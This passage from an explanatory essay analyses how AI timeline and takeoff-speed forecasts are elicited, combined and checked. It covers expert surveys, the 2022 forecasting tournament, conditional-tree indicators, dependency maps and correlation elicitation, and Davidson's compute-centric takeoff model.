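This can mislead anyone who builds a forecast from survey answers. If a forecaster dated the start of takeoff using questions with fixed probabilities and its end using questions with fixed years, the figures above would imply a 17-year takeoff even if the start and the end were the same event.

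Wording can also change what a number means. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. The institute asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report at first presented this as a plain probability, and the institute corrected it after criticism. A member could expect a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario while being almost sure that most would choose another.

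### Combining the conflicting answers

Adamczewski treats the task and occupation questions as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. His pooled forecast gives automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He worried that readers given two dates would pick the one that suited them. Of the first 20 articles he found that cite the survey, seven gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, and the seventh gave both.

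Adamczewski also took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean. For 2080 and 2100, opinion on occupations is polarised, with one large group giving full automation a probability near zero and another a probability near one. Taking the mean applies the law of total probability with each respondent as an equally likely scenario, so a confident minority can move the mean a long way. The median depends much less on how extreme the minority is. He chose the median for convenience and has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He also replaced the fitted curves, some of which fit the answers badly, but this barely changed the total.

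Pooling the answers gives a single date but doesn't remove the contradiction. If the occupation question misled people, half of the pooled data has the same fault. Asking the same researchers both questions, pointing out any conflict, and letting them revise would be more informative. A single date also leaves out how much respondents disagree. In Adamczewski's results, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities for 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%.

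AI Impacts ran a newer wave in 2024. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the respondents' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But the median date for solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, a few years later than in the 2023 wave, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

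### The tournament's inputs and its direct answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 forecasters were 80 superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, and 89 experts, some of them in fields other than AI. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

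Three of the questions were about the price of computing power, spending on the largest AI training run, and the efficiency of training an image classifier. Hadshar and the institute later turned the answers into starting values and growth rates for Cotra's biological anchors model, and kept her estimates of the computing power needed. They also put the answers on spending and efficiency into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. That model has a similar structure but estimates the computing power needed from scaling laws, which describe how AI performance improves with more computing power and data.

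The Direct Approach model gives a median date for transformative AI of 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs, 2052 with the experts' inputs, and 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs. Hadshar reports that the largest cause of the difference is the estimates of spending growth, which Epoch AI put at 34% to 91% a year and the superforecasters at 6% to 11%.

After the tournament, the institute asked forecasters directly for the probability of transformative AI by 2070. It defined transformative AI as a year in which world GDP is more than 15% above its previous peak.

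| Probability of transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their inputs in the biological anchors model | 35% | – |
| Their inputs in the Direct Approach model | 53% | 65% |
| Their direct answers | 3.75% | 16% |

So the forecasters' inputs imply probabilities several times higher than the ones they gave directly. One reason is that the models only estimate when someone could train a transformative system. For the economy to grow by 15% in a year, companies would also have to build the system and deploy it widely. If a superforecaster accepts the 53%, then by the chain rule, the probability of such growth by 2070, given that training is feasible by then, can be at most 0.0375 / 0.53, or 7%. For the experts, the limit is 25%. Both positions are internally consistent, though 7% is very low.

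The tournament's answers on a milestone called "advanced AI" suggest that this is a large part of the explanation. The median date was 2060 among some 33 superforecasters and 2046 among about two dozen experts, a few years earlier than the Direct Approach dates. The forecasters' inputs therefore fit fairly well with their views on when AI will be highly capable. The conflict is mostly between their forecasts of highly capable AI and their forecasts of explosive growth.

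Forecasters may also have doubted the models. Someone can predict chip prices and budgets without believing that enough computing power produces transformative AI, and Hadshar warns against reading the models' outputs as the forecasters' overall views. The efficiency question was also a poor proxy for algorithmic progress. One team noted that the public leaderboard for efficient image classifiers had received no entries, which is a reason to expect few new records there but not to expect slow progress in AI.

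Another possible cause is that the models combine the group's median for each input, which may produce a set of views that no single forecaster holds. Some teams argued in writing that the inputs were linked. They expected cheaper computation and better algorithms to hold spending down after 2030, so fast progress on one input would go with slow growth in another. Another forecaster gave an extremely high figure for spending because AI might cause explosive economic growth. High spending would then be a result of transformative AI, and a model that treats it only as a cause would use the answer incorrectly.

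These links especially affect the range of dates. For the most aggressive case in Cotra's model, Hadshar set all three inputs to values that forecasters gave a 5% chance of beating, and described the result as one end of a 90% interval. If the inputs are independent, the chance of beating all three values is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The description is correct only if the inputs always move together, and some of the forecasters argued the opposite.

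Some of the inputs were out of date within months. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated $60 million for 2023. Hadshar found it striking that these forecasts were already wrong, since they were made two years after Cotra's and for an earlier date. More accurate figures would have raised the models' probabilities and widened the gap between them and the direct answers.

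### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2047 or 2070, but many shorter-term ones have resolved. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in one survey was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. The survey's respondents, whom Epoch AI loosely describes as junior AI professionals, expected unusually fast progress. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040.

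In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from a wider range of groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had joined LEAP in 2025, and his own forecasts were above average but too low on several measures.

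| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI completes with 80% success | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
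| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The ranking does not hold for every question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the superforecasters' median for the task length was 3.5 hours and the experts' was 3.4 hours. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

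Company leaders look worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions. By September 2026, only one of its five settled predictions had come true, and company leaders had made three of the four that failed. One was Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately picks the loudest claims. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd treats it as roughly right.

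Todd's misses are correlated. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That one judgement lowered his forecasts for several measures at once, and other forecasters may have made the same mistake. A long list of misses is therefore weaker evidence about a group's skill than it would be if the misses were independent. If progress had returned to its pre-2024 pace, the same forecasting habits would have made the superforecasters look better and the company leaders look worse.

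Most forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. This partly supports the superforecasters' view that capable AI need not bring explosive growth, but two or three years of evidence can't justify a probability as low as 7% for 2070. The superforecasters may never have had that figure in mind, since it was calculated by dividing their answer to one question by a number that a model produced from their answers to others. To find out, the institute would have to ask them how likely explosive growth is if AI becomes that capable.

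## Asking experts how sub-questions are linked

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked forecasters conditional questions of this kind, but about human extinction instead of economic growth. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes their search for events in the next few years or decades that would change people's forecasts of a distant outcome. A conditional tree starts with the probability of that outcome, branches on whether an earlier event happens, and ends each branch with a revised probability.

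### From interviews to forecasting questions

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, each for about an hour. The interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then named an indicator, meaning an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would change their estimate a lot, and gave their new estimate if it happened. Most repeated this for later dates such as 2050 and 2070, producing a sequence of increasingly strong warning signs. These dates were too late for people with short timelines, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own.

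Most of the indicators were too vague to resolve, so a team of writers turned them into 75 precise questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have excluded many people in some country from ordinary life, for instance by keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then drew up a shortlist and asked for about 20 minutes of thought on each question on it. The forecasters estimated the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. The chance of extinction if it didn't happen follows from the law of total probability. They rated 13 of the interview questions this way, along with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

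### Value of information

To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the "value of information" of each one, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from its answer. If U is the final outcome and c the indicator,

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a forecast that moves from p to q, it is

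D(q, p) = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a forecaster gives full automation of AI research by 2030 a probability of 20%. The indicator is some impressive result on long programming projects by the end of 2027, which has a 25% chance. If it happens, the forecast rises to 50%, and if it doesn't, the forecast falls to 10%. The divergences are 0.322 and 0.053, so

VOI = 0.25 × 0.322 + 0.75 × 0.053 = 0.120 bits

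No question could be worth more to this forecaster than 0.722 bits, the value of learning for certain whether the automation will happen. The indicator is worth 17% of that maximum. McCaslin and colleagues report this percentage because the raw value is always tiny for someone who is already nearly sure of the outcome.

A more dramatic indicator can be worth less if it is unlikely to occur. An event that would raise the same forecast from 20% to 90%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, is worth about 2% of the maximum. The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest such events.

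In decision theory, the value of information usually means how much the information would improve a decision. The measure here doesn't take decisions into account, so a question can score well even if nobody would act differently on the answer.

### Nine times as informative

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions that resolve later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question scored only 6.3% of the maximum, and the best popular question scored 0.3%.

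The comparison favours the interview questions, because most of them were shortlisted for scoring well in an earlier round. The researchers chose the popular questions by how many people had answered them, and platforms don't select questions for what they reveal about extinction. So the result shows that a deliberate search finds more informative questions, but not that a typical interview question is nine times better.

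The sample is also tiny. The 2030 question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life scored 3.6% on average, but it scored 25% for one superforecaster and averaged about 0.5% for the other seven. That superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so half of their 0.1% estimate came from the case in which it happens. Without that single answer, the lead of the interview questions that resolve by 2030 would shrink by about a third.

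For anyone interested in timelines, the main limitation is that the final question was about extinction. Of the interview questions, 59% concerned "acceleration", meaning AI capabilities or investment. The category accounts for 36% of the topic labels, since many questions have more than one label. But the scores measure only how informative these questions are about extinction.

| Indicator | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: change in extinction forecast | Experts: chance | Experts: change in extinction forecast |
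|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | × 2.5 | 17% | × 1.2 |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | 53% | × 1.0 | 60% | × 1.4 |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 34% | × 0.8 | 46% | × 1.5 |

The experts in the table are a separate group of 11 people, and four to six of them answered each question. Their average probability of extinction was 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters.

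Whether machines match human intelligence by 2040 is nearly a timeline question, yet on average the answer would not change the superforecasters' extinction forecast. In the 2022 tournament, they also treated capability and its consequences as largely separate. The last row shows that people can disagree about the direction of a link. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI probably has no AGI, while the experts were presumably thinking of a world with unaligned AGI.

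The method takes a lot of work. It required more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to be interviewed. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, or using language models for part of the work, which a later section discusses. Nobody knows yet whether the forecasters would change their minds as they predicted, because the earliest questions from the study resolve in 2030. Ten questions are open to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

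### Every combination of four questions

Rating indicators one at a time does not show how they are linked. The researchers therefore took four of the highest-scoring questions and listed all 16 combinations of yes and no answers. Seven superforecasters gave the probability of each combination, and the probability of extinction if it occurred. This method asks for a joint distribution directly. If all four events happened, the average forecast of extinction would be 10.7 times higher, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times its current level.

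One of the four events is a panel of experts concluding that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and fairly cheap to make. Another is AI unintentionally killing more than a million people, followed by an ineffective response. The forecasters gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen. In the earlier survey, the average forecasts for the two events were 39% and 6%, which would give a 2.3% chance of both if they were independent. The forecasters therefore seem to see little connection between the two, although the surveys were months apart and the averages are not strictly comparable.

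The average probability of extinction was 0.94% in this survey, almost four times the earlier figure. Two forecasters had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, but these increases would bring the average to at most about 0.8%. The rest probably comes from how the researchers combined the answers. They averaged people's probabilities for each combination, separately averaged their probabilities of extinction given that combination, and multiplied the two averages. This mixes one person's probability for a combination with other people's estimates of its risk, much as Bates mixed respondents by drawing each premise from a different one. The result is too high if the people who think a combination is most dangerous also think it is least likely, like the superforecaster with the 0.5% estimate.

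Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. Specifying their joint distribution takes 15 probabilities, since all 16 must sum to 1. For the ten steps in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, it would take 1,023. With more than a handful of questions, someone has to decide which links matter and leave out the rest.

### Maps of linked questions

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) expands Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk. In the expanded diagram, each question is a node, and an arrow between two nodes means that the answer to one affects the probabilities for the other.

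*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, one of the project's explanatory posts, argues that short timelines make a sudden jump in capability more likely. If high-level machine intelligence arrives soon, few fundamental breakthroughs can still be missing. Each one then accounts for a large part of the remaining progress, so the last may take AI from well below human level to human level.

The strength of this link depends on both arrows. Say that few breakthroughs remain with probability 0.7 if the timeline is short and 0.3 if it is long, and that a jump has a probability of 0.5 if few remain and 0.1 otherwise. Then

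P(jump | short timeline) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38

P(jump | long timeline) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

Each arrow changes the probability of the next answer by 40 percentage points, but across two arrows in a row the change is only 16 points. Dependence weakens quickly over several uncertain steps, so two questions that are far apart on the map may be nearly independent unless a shorter path also connects them.

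Another path in the map runs in the opposite direction, through "hardware overhang", where developers have enough computing power when high-level machine intelligence arrives to immediately run many copies or speed them up. Overhang is more likely if the arrival date is late, which is also why Kokotajlo thinks a late start could mean a fast takeoff. The map can't show whether short timelines go with fast takeoffs until someone quantifies both paths.

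The project also identifies a common cause of the jump and the growth rate, which is how hard it is to make AI slightly more intelligent once it is near the human level. If this is easy, fewer breakthroughs are probably needed, which makes a jump more likely, and the economy should also grow faster afterwards. A forecaster who estimated the two separately would miss this connection.

An arrow can represent evidence rather than a cause. For example, a short timeline is evidence that few breakthroughs are missing, but it isn't the reason few are missing. This can feel backwards, as acknowledged in the posts. Arrows also can't form a loop, so the map has trouble representing AI that speeds up the research leading to better AI.

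For timelines, the project models several routes to high-level machine intelligence and takes the date of whichever succeeds first. The modellers noted that this date tends to be too early if the errors for the routes are independent, because the first route to succeed will often be one they were too optimistic about. But each route needs both hardware and software, and taking the later of those two dates biases the estimate for the route towards being too late. They didn't know which bias was larger. Both would shrink if the errors were shared, since the estimates would then tend to be wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

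The software can calculate results from probabilities, but the team first wanted to check that experts understood the questions in the same way. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes an exercise in which people sort cards with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. At that stage the team had tried it only internally. Experts' answers could also change the map itself. In the post's example, if an expert says that the pace of hardware progress depends on whether early AI speeds up economic growth, the map needs an arrow from growth to hardware.

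Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, use a map for the narrower purpose of finding early warning signs. They argue that surveys of AI timelines can't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. In their method, experts list the milestones on the way to some major development in AI, work out together how the milestones depend on each other, and look for those that many others depend on. Cremer and Whittlestone call these "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

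They mention better data efficiency in deep learning as a possible canary. In a map of AI progress, arrows might lead from it to learning a job from ordinary training, drawing conclusions from a few large experiments, and working in fields with little recorded data. Data efficiency would then be a common cause of all three, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the chance of reaching them all.

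Counting arrows is an easy way to choose which milestones to monitor, but it ignores how likely each milestone is. If everyone already expects a milestone next year, they will learn very little when it arrives, however many others depend on it. Calculating the value of information corrects for this, but it requires asking experts for many more numbers.

### Putting a number on a link

An interviewer can measure the dependence between quantities such as growth rates in several ways. The table uses algorithmic progress and spending as an example, and its last column assumes that the two follow a joint normal distribution.

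| Method | Question for the expert | Answer if independent | Answer if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | If algorithmic progress is above your median, what is the chance that spending is too? | 50% | 67% |
| Conditional quantile | If algorithmic progress reaches your 90th percentile, what is your new median for spending? | The old median | The old 74th percentile |
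| Direct correlation | How closely do the two move together, from −1 to 1? | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two questions are about events an expert can imagine, but small differences in the answers change the implied correlation a lot. On the same assumption, an answer of 60% to the first question implies a correlation of 0.31, and 70% implies 0.59. Many people would find it hard to choose between 60% and 70%. Asking for the correlation directly avoids the conversion, but the expert needs a sense of how strong a correlation of 0.3 or 0.6 is.

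A single correlation also gives little information about how often extreme values occur together. If two quantities follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 and one is in its top 5%, the other has a 24% chance of being in its own top 5%. Under other distributions with the same correlation, that chance can be much higher or much lower. This matters for AI forecasts because very early dates come from several inputs being unusually favourable at once. *Sequential refined partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (Werner and colleagues, 2018) concentrates on conditional exceedance probabilities, the chance that one quantity is above some level given that another is above a level of its own. An interviewer can ask for these probabilities at high levels as well as at the median.

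The answers also have to be consistent with each other. If spending has a correlation of 0.9 with chip production, and chip production has a correlation of 0.9 with algorithmic progress, then spending and algorithmic progress must have a correlation of at least 0.62. An expert who estimates each pair separately can easily violate this limit. At first, the superforecasters in the conditional trees study often made the simpler error of giving answers that implied a higher probability of the indicator and extinction both happening than of extinction happening at all. The survey software flagged these cases and prompted the forecasters to revise their answers.

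The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of parameters. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has 33 parameters, which form 528 pairs, while METR's alternative has eight, which form 28. Modellers therefore usually ask about only a few pairs or look for shared causes.

People may also answer a question about evidence as if it were about causes. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study was surprised that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot, a harmful but limited incident, as without one. Such an incident might reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting, but it would also be evidence that AI is dangerous, and the conditional probability has to account for both. Similarly, the answer to "How likely is a fast takeoff if the Automated Coder arrives in 2028?" has to account for what forecasters would learn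 about the world from an early arrival, as well as what the arrival would cause.

Researchers have used such methods where there is little data on how quantities move together. In a study in Werner's thesis, *Eliciting dependence for probabilistic uncertainty modelling*, experts judged how the future antibiotic resistance rates of different combinations of bacteria and drugs depend on each other, to help decide which antibiotics to develop. As with AI, the quantities lie in the future and may share causes, so forecasting each one separately is not enough.

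The closest thing to this for AI is a public Metaculus question, *How correlated will progress be across subfields of AI* (2021), which covered 2021 to 2025. The median forecast from 18 forecasters was 0.16, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 0.05 and 0.31. By Harris's formula, even a correlation as low as 0.16 among ten equally uncertain subfields makes the standard deviation of their total progress 1.6 times what it would be if they were independent. The factor is 1.2 for a correlation of 0.05 and 1.9 for 0.31.

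The question closed in January 2025, and Metaculus had not resolved it as of that August. The answer would depend heavily on the measure. Month-to-month progress in vision and language could be weakly correlated because new results arrive irregularly, even if a shared cause makes both fields advance much faster over a decade.

### Forecasts under different scenarios

Asking for a complete forecast under each scenario avoids correlations altogether. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, published a survey in 2026 that did this for the economic effects of AI. The respondents were economists, people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, superforecasters and members of the public. They forecast GDP growth and other outcomes both overall and for a scenario of rapid AI progress, and gave the probability of that scenario. For the slower scenarios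 combined, the researchers calculated the forecast that would make each person's answers consistent:

forecast if slower = (overall forecast − P(rapid) × forecast if rapid) / P(slower)

This can expose a conflict that separate questions would hide. For instance, if someone gives rapid progress a 50% chance, expects 8% annual growth if it happens and forecasts 3% overall, they have implied that the economy will otherwise shrink by 2% a year. Most people would want to revise one of those numbers. The survey included checks for such inconsistencies and a process for updating answers.

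Conditional forecasts also show what people disagree about. To explain its analysis, the NBER paper uses two invented forecasters.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if slower | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A's and B's overall forecasts differ by 1.6 percentage points. If B adopted A's 40% chance of rapid progress and changed nothing else, B's overall forecast would rise to 3.8% and the gap would shrink to 0.6 points. So about two-thirds of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress, and the rest is about what it will do to the economy. Readers couldn't work this out from the overall forecasts alone.

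*Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about work from 2023 and 2024, recommends conditional forecasts for comparing two people's models of the world. They would also suit the dispute over timelines and takeoff. A survey could ask each forecaster for the probability that the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2029, and for the length of takeoff if it does and if it doesn't. The two lengths would show whether that person expects short timelines to go with fast takeoffs or with slow ones.

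## Davidson's takeoff model: one set of inputs for both questions

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy presents a model that calculates timelines and takeoff speed from the same inputs. The link between short timelines and fast takeoffs therefore follows from the model, rather than from a survey of whether people expect them to go together. Davidson extends Cotra's biological anchors model, which forecasts a single date, to cover the whole of takeoff, from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He counts AI as able to do a task if organisations could profitably hand the task over to it within a year, whether or not they do.

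### Distance divided by speed

Davidson treats AI progress as movement along one scale, the effective compute of the largest training run. His median estimate is that AI able to do every cognitive task, which he calls AGI, would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with the algorithms of 2020. He took this from Cotra's anchors and raised it tenfold because his bar is higher than hers. AI able to do only 20% of the tasks would take less, and he calls the ratio between the two amounts the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% point at 10³² FLOP. Then

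takeoff in years = gap in orders of magnitude / orders of magnitude gained per year

If AI never helped with the work, Davidson would expect an average speed of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff would last eight years.

There is little evidence on the size of the gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed from their abilities that two more steps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cover the gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, and extrapolating that relationship to a brain ten times larger suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude. But AI can be excellent at some tasks and useless at others, so it may reach 20% long before 100%. The gap would also exceed five orders of magnitude if the easiest tasks need only short-horizon training and the hardest need long-horizon training.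 Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible. At a constant speed, takeoff would last two years at the low end of that range and sixteen at the high end.

### The feedback loop

The speed depends on three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Because these factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add. Davidson assumed that investment would accelerate once AI could do about 6% of tasks, when companies and governments "wake up" to its potential. He estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative software research gives about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and each doubling of cumulative hardware research gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar.

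AI then contributes to the research. If it does a share x of the research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research speeds up by a factor of at least

1 / (1 − x)

With half of the tasks automated, research goes at least twice as fast. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, and Davidson assumes that this extra work can partly make up for scarce human work. Under his best guess for how much it can make up, automating a fraction x of the tasks speeds up research by a factor of up to 1 / (1 − x)³, which is eight when half are automated.

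For one pass through the loop, with his growth rates and the smallest speed-up, suppose effective compute has just reached 10³² FLOP, AI can do 20% of tasks, and each further order of magnitude adds 20 percentage points. Without AI's help, software would improve by 31% a year, FLOP per dollar by 23% and spending by 23%. This total of 77% would multiply effective compute by 2.2. With 20% of research automated, research goes 1.25 times as fast, so software improves by 39% and FLOP per dollar by 29%. The total is now 91%, which multiplies effective compute by 2.5. At 2.5 × 10³² FLOP, AI can do 28% of tasks, so research goes 1.39 times as fast in the next year.

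| Years since the 20% point | Effective compute | Tasks AI can do | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10³² | 20% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 7 × 10³² | 36% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 7 × 10³³ | 56% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 2 × 10³⁵ | 86% | 7.3 |

AI can do every task after about 6.4 years, compared with 12 years if it never helped. The share of tasks it can do rises by 36 percentage points in the first four years, and the remaining 44 points take less than two and a half years.

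This example is too slow in leaving out the larger speed-ups, but too fast in ignoring that a burst of research adds less as the stock of past research grows. Davidson's full simulation includes both effects, along with a growing economy that pays for larger training runs. With his best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years without AI's help and 5 years with it. The Monte Carlo median is lower, at 2.9 years, because many runs have a narrower gap and because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

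### Why a lower requirement shortens both

Davidson ran the simulation with two distributions for the training requirement, one centred on about 10³⁶ FLOP and the other on about 10³¹.

| | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Median year in which AI can do all cognitive tasks | 2043 | 2034 |
| Median takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Chance of a takeoff under a year, simulation | about 15% | about 30% |
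| Chance of a takeoff under a year, Davidson's own view | about 25% | about 40% |

The simulation's percentages are interpolated between the percentiles Davidson published. His own estimates, from the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, are about ten points higher, mostly because he allows for a sudden jump in AI progress that the simulation leaves out. Comparing the simulation's 15% with his own 40% would therefore exaggerate the effect of the requirement.

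A lower requirement brings the date forward and also shortens takeoff, partly because it limits the gap between the compute needed for AI to do 20% of tasks and the compute needed to do all of them. Davidson judged that 20% would take more than 10²⁷ effective FLOP. The gap is therefore at most nine orders of magnitude if doing all tasks takes 10³⁶, and at most four if it takes 10³¹.

A low requirement also raises the speed. The quickest way to enlarge a training run is to use a bigger share of the world's AI chips for it, which works only until the share nears its limit. In 2023, Davidson thought this share could still grow by three or four orders of magnitude, but that by 2030 it could grow by only one or two more. If the requirement is low, takeoff begins while most of that room is left. A gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross, but a gap of two then takes two or three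 years rather than four, because a rising share of chips quickly covers one of the two orders.

Davidson entered some further correlations by hand, such as the one between the requirement and the growth of investment, and suspects he made them too strong. But part of the dependence comes from checking the inputs against the present. When a set of inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, he kept the requirement and redrew the other inputs.

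This links two inputs, the requirement and the gap. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to be 10³¹ or 10³⁶, and the gap is independently two or six orders of magnitude. A requirement of 10³¹ with a gap of six puts the 20% point at 10²⁵, which training runs have already passed, so that combination is ruled out. The gap must then be two if the requirement is 10³¹, but can still be two or six if it is 10³⁶.

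Comparing the two distributions in the table captures only a small part of the dependence between date and takeoff. The chance of full automation by 2034 is about 50% with the lower median and 23% with the higher one. If someone gives each distribution equal weight, and treats date and takeoff as independent within each, the chance of both full automation by 2034 and a takeoff under a year is 9.2%, compared with 8.2% from multiplying the overall probabilities. Most of the dependence lies within each distribution, because each spans many orders of magnitude, and only the individual simulation runs preserve that part. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years from the model without a requirement of at least 10³⁸.

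### When an early date goes with a slow takeoff

The gap has the opposite effect from the requirement. If the requirement is fixed at 10³⁶ and the gap is six orders of magnitude, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³⁰ and starts to speed up research early. If the gap is two orders of magnitude, AI reaches that level only at 10³⁴. The wider gap therefore makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner. In Davidson's model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays AGI by about three.

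So whether a forecaster should expect early dates to go with fast or slow takeoffs depends on what they are unsure about. They should expect fast takeoffs with early dates if they are confident about the gap but not the requirement, and slow ones if they are confident about the requirement but not the gap. Davidson ranks the requirement as the most important input for takeoff speed and the gap as the second, which is why fast takeoffs mostly go with early dates in his results.

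Computing power that builds up during a long wait for AGI can also reverse the link, but it mainly affects the later period from AGI to superintelligence. A three-month training run of 10³⁶ effective FLOP needs about 10²⁹ FLOP per second. If one AGI runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, Davidson's best guess, the same computers can then run about 10 trillion copies. After a three-month run of 10²⁸ effective FLOP, the computers used could run only about 100,000 copies, a few times the number of people who worked on AI algorithms in 2023. Davidson expects superintelligence within a year of AGI unless people deliberately slow down, but he says there might be too few copies to speed up research much if, for example, the training requirement is below 10²⁸. The effect is weaker if an AGI that takes less compute to train also takes less compute to run.

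This partly reconciles Davidson with Kokotajlo's suggestion that a late start could mean a faster takeoff, because the two takeoffs end at different points. Kokotajlo's continues to superintelligence, while Davidson's ends roughly where the abundance of copies begins to matter. A forecaster can expect, without contradiction, that easily trained AI will go quickly from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% and progress more slowly after that.

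### GATE: spending as a result of the model

Davidson called his own treatment of investment "hacky" because spending simply speeds up at the moment of waking up. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, an imaginary planner sets investment instead. Each year, the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips and AI research to make people as well off as possible over time. The more the planner expects to gain from automation, the more of today's output it puts into AI.

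The technical paper on *GATE* gives the growth rate of software efficiency as

growth of S = constant × S^−0.32 × (research spending)^0.14

where S is the efficiency already reached. Ten times the research budget raises the growth rate by 38%, while each tenfold gain in efficiency cuts it by half. Hardware follows the same kind of equation, with the same exponent on spending but a smaller one on efficiency, so each tenfold gain slows it by only about 16%. Better algorithms improve every chip in use but better hardware improves only new chips, a distinction that the economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, considered both new and critical.

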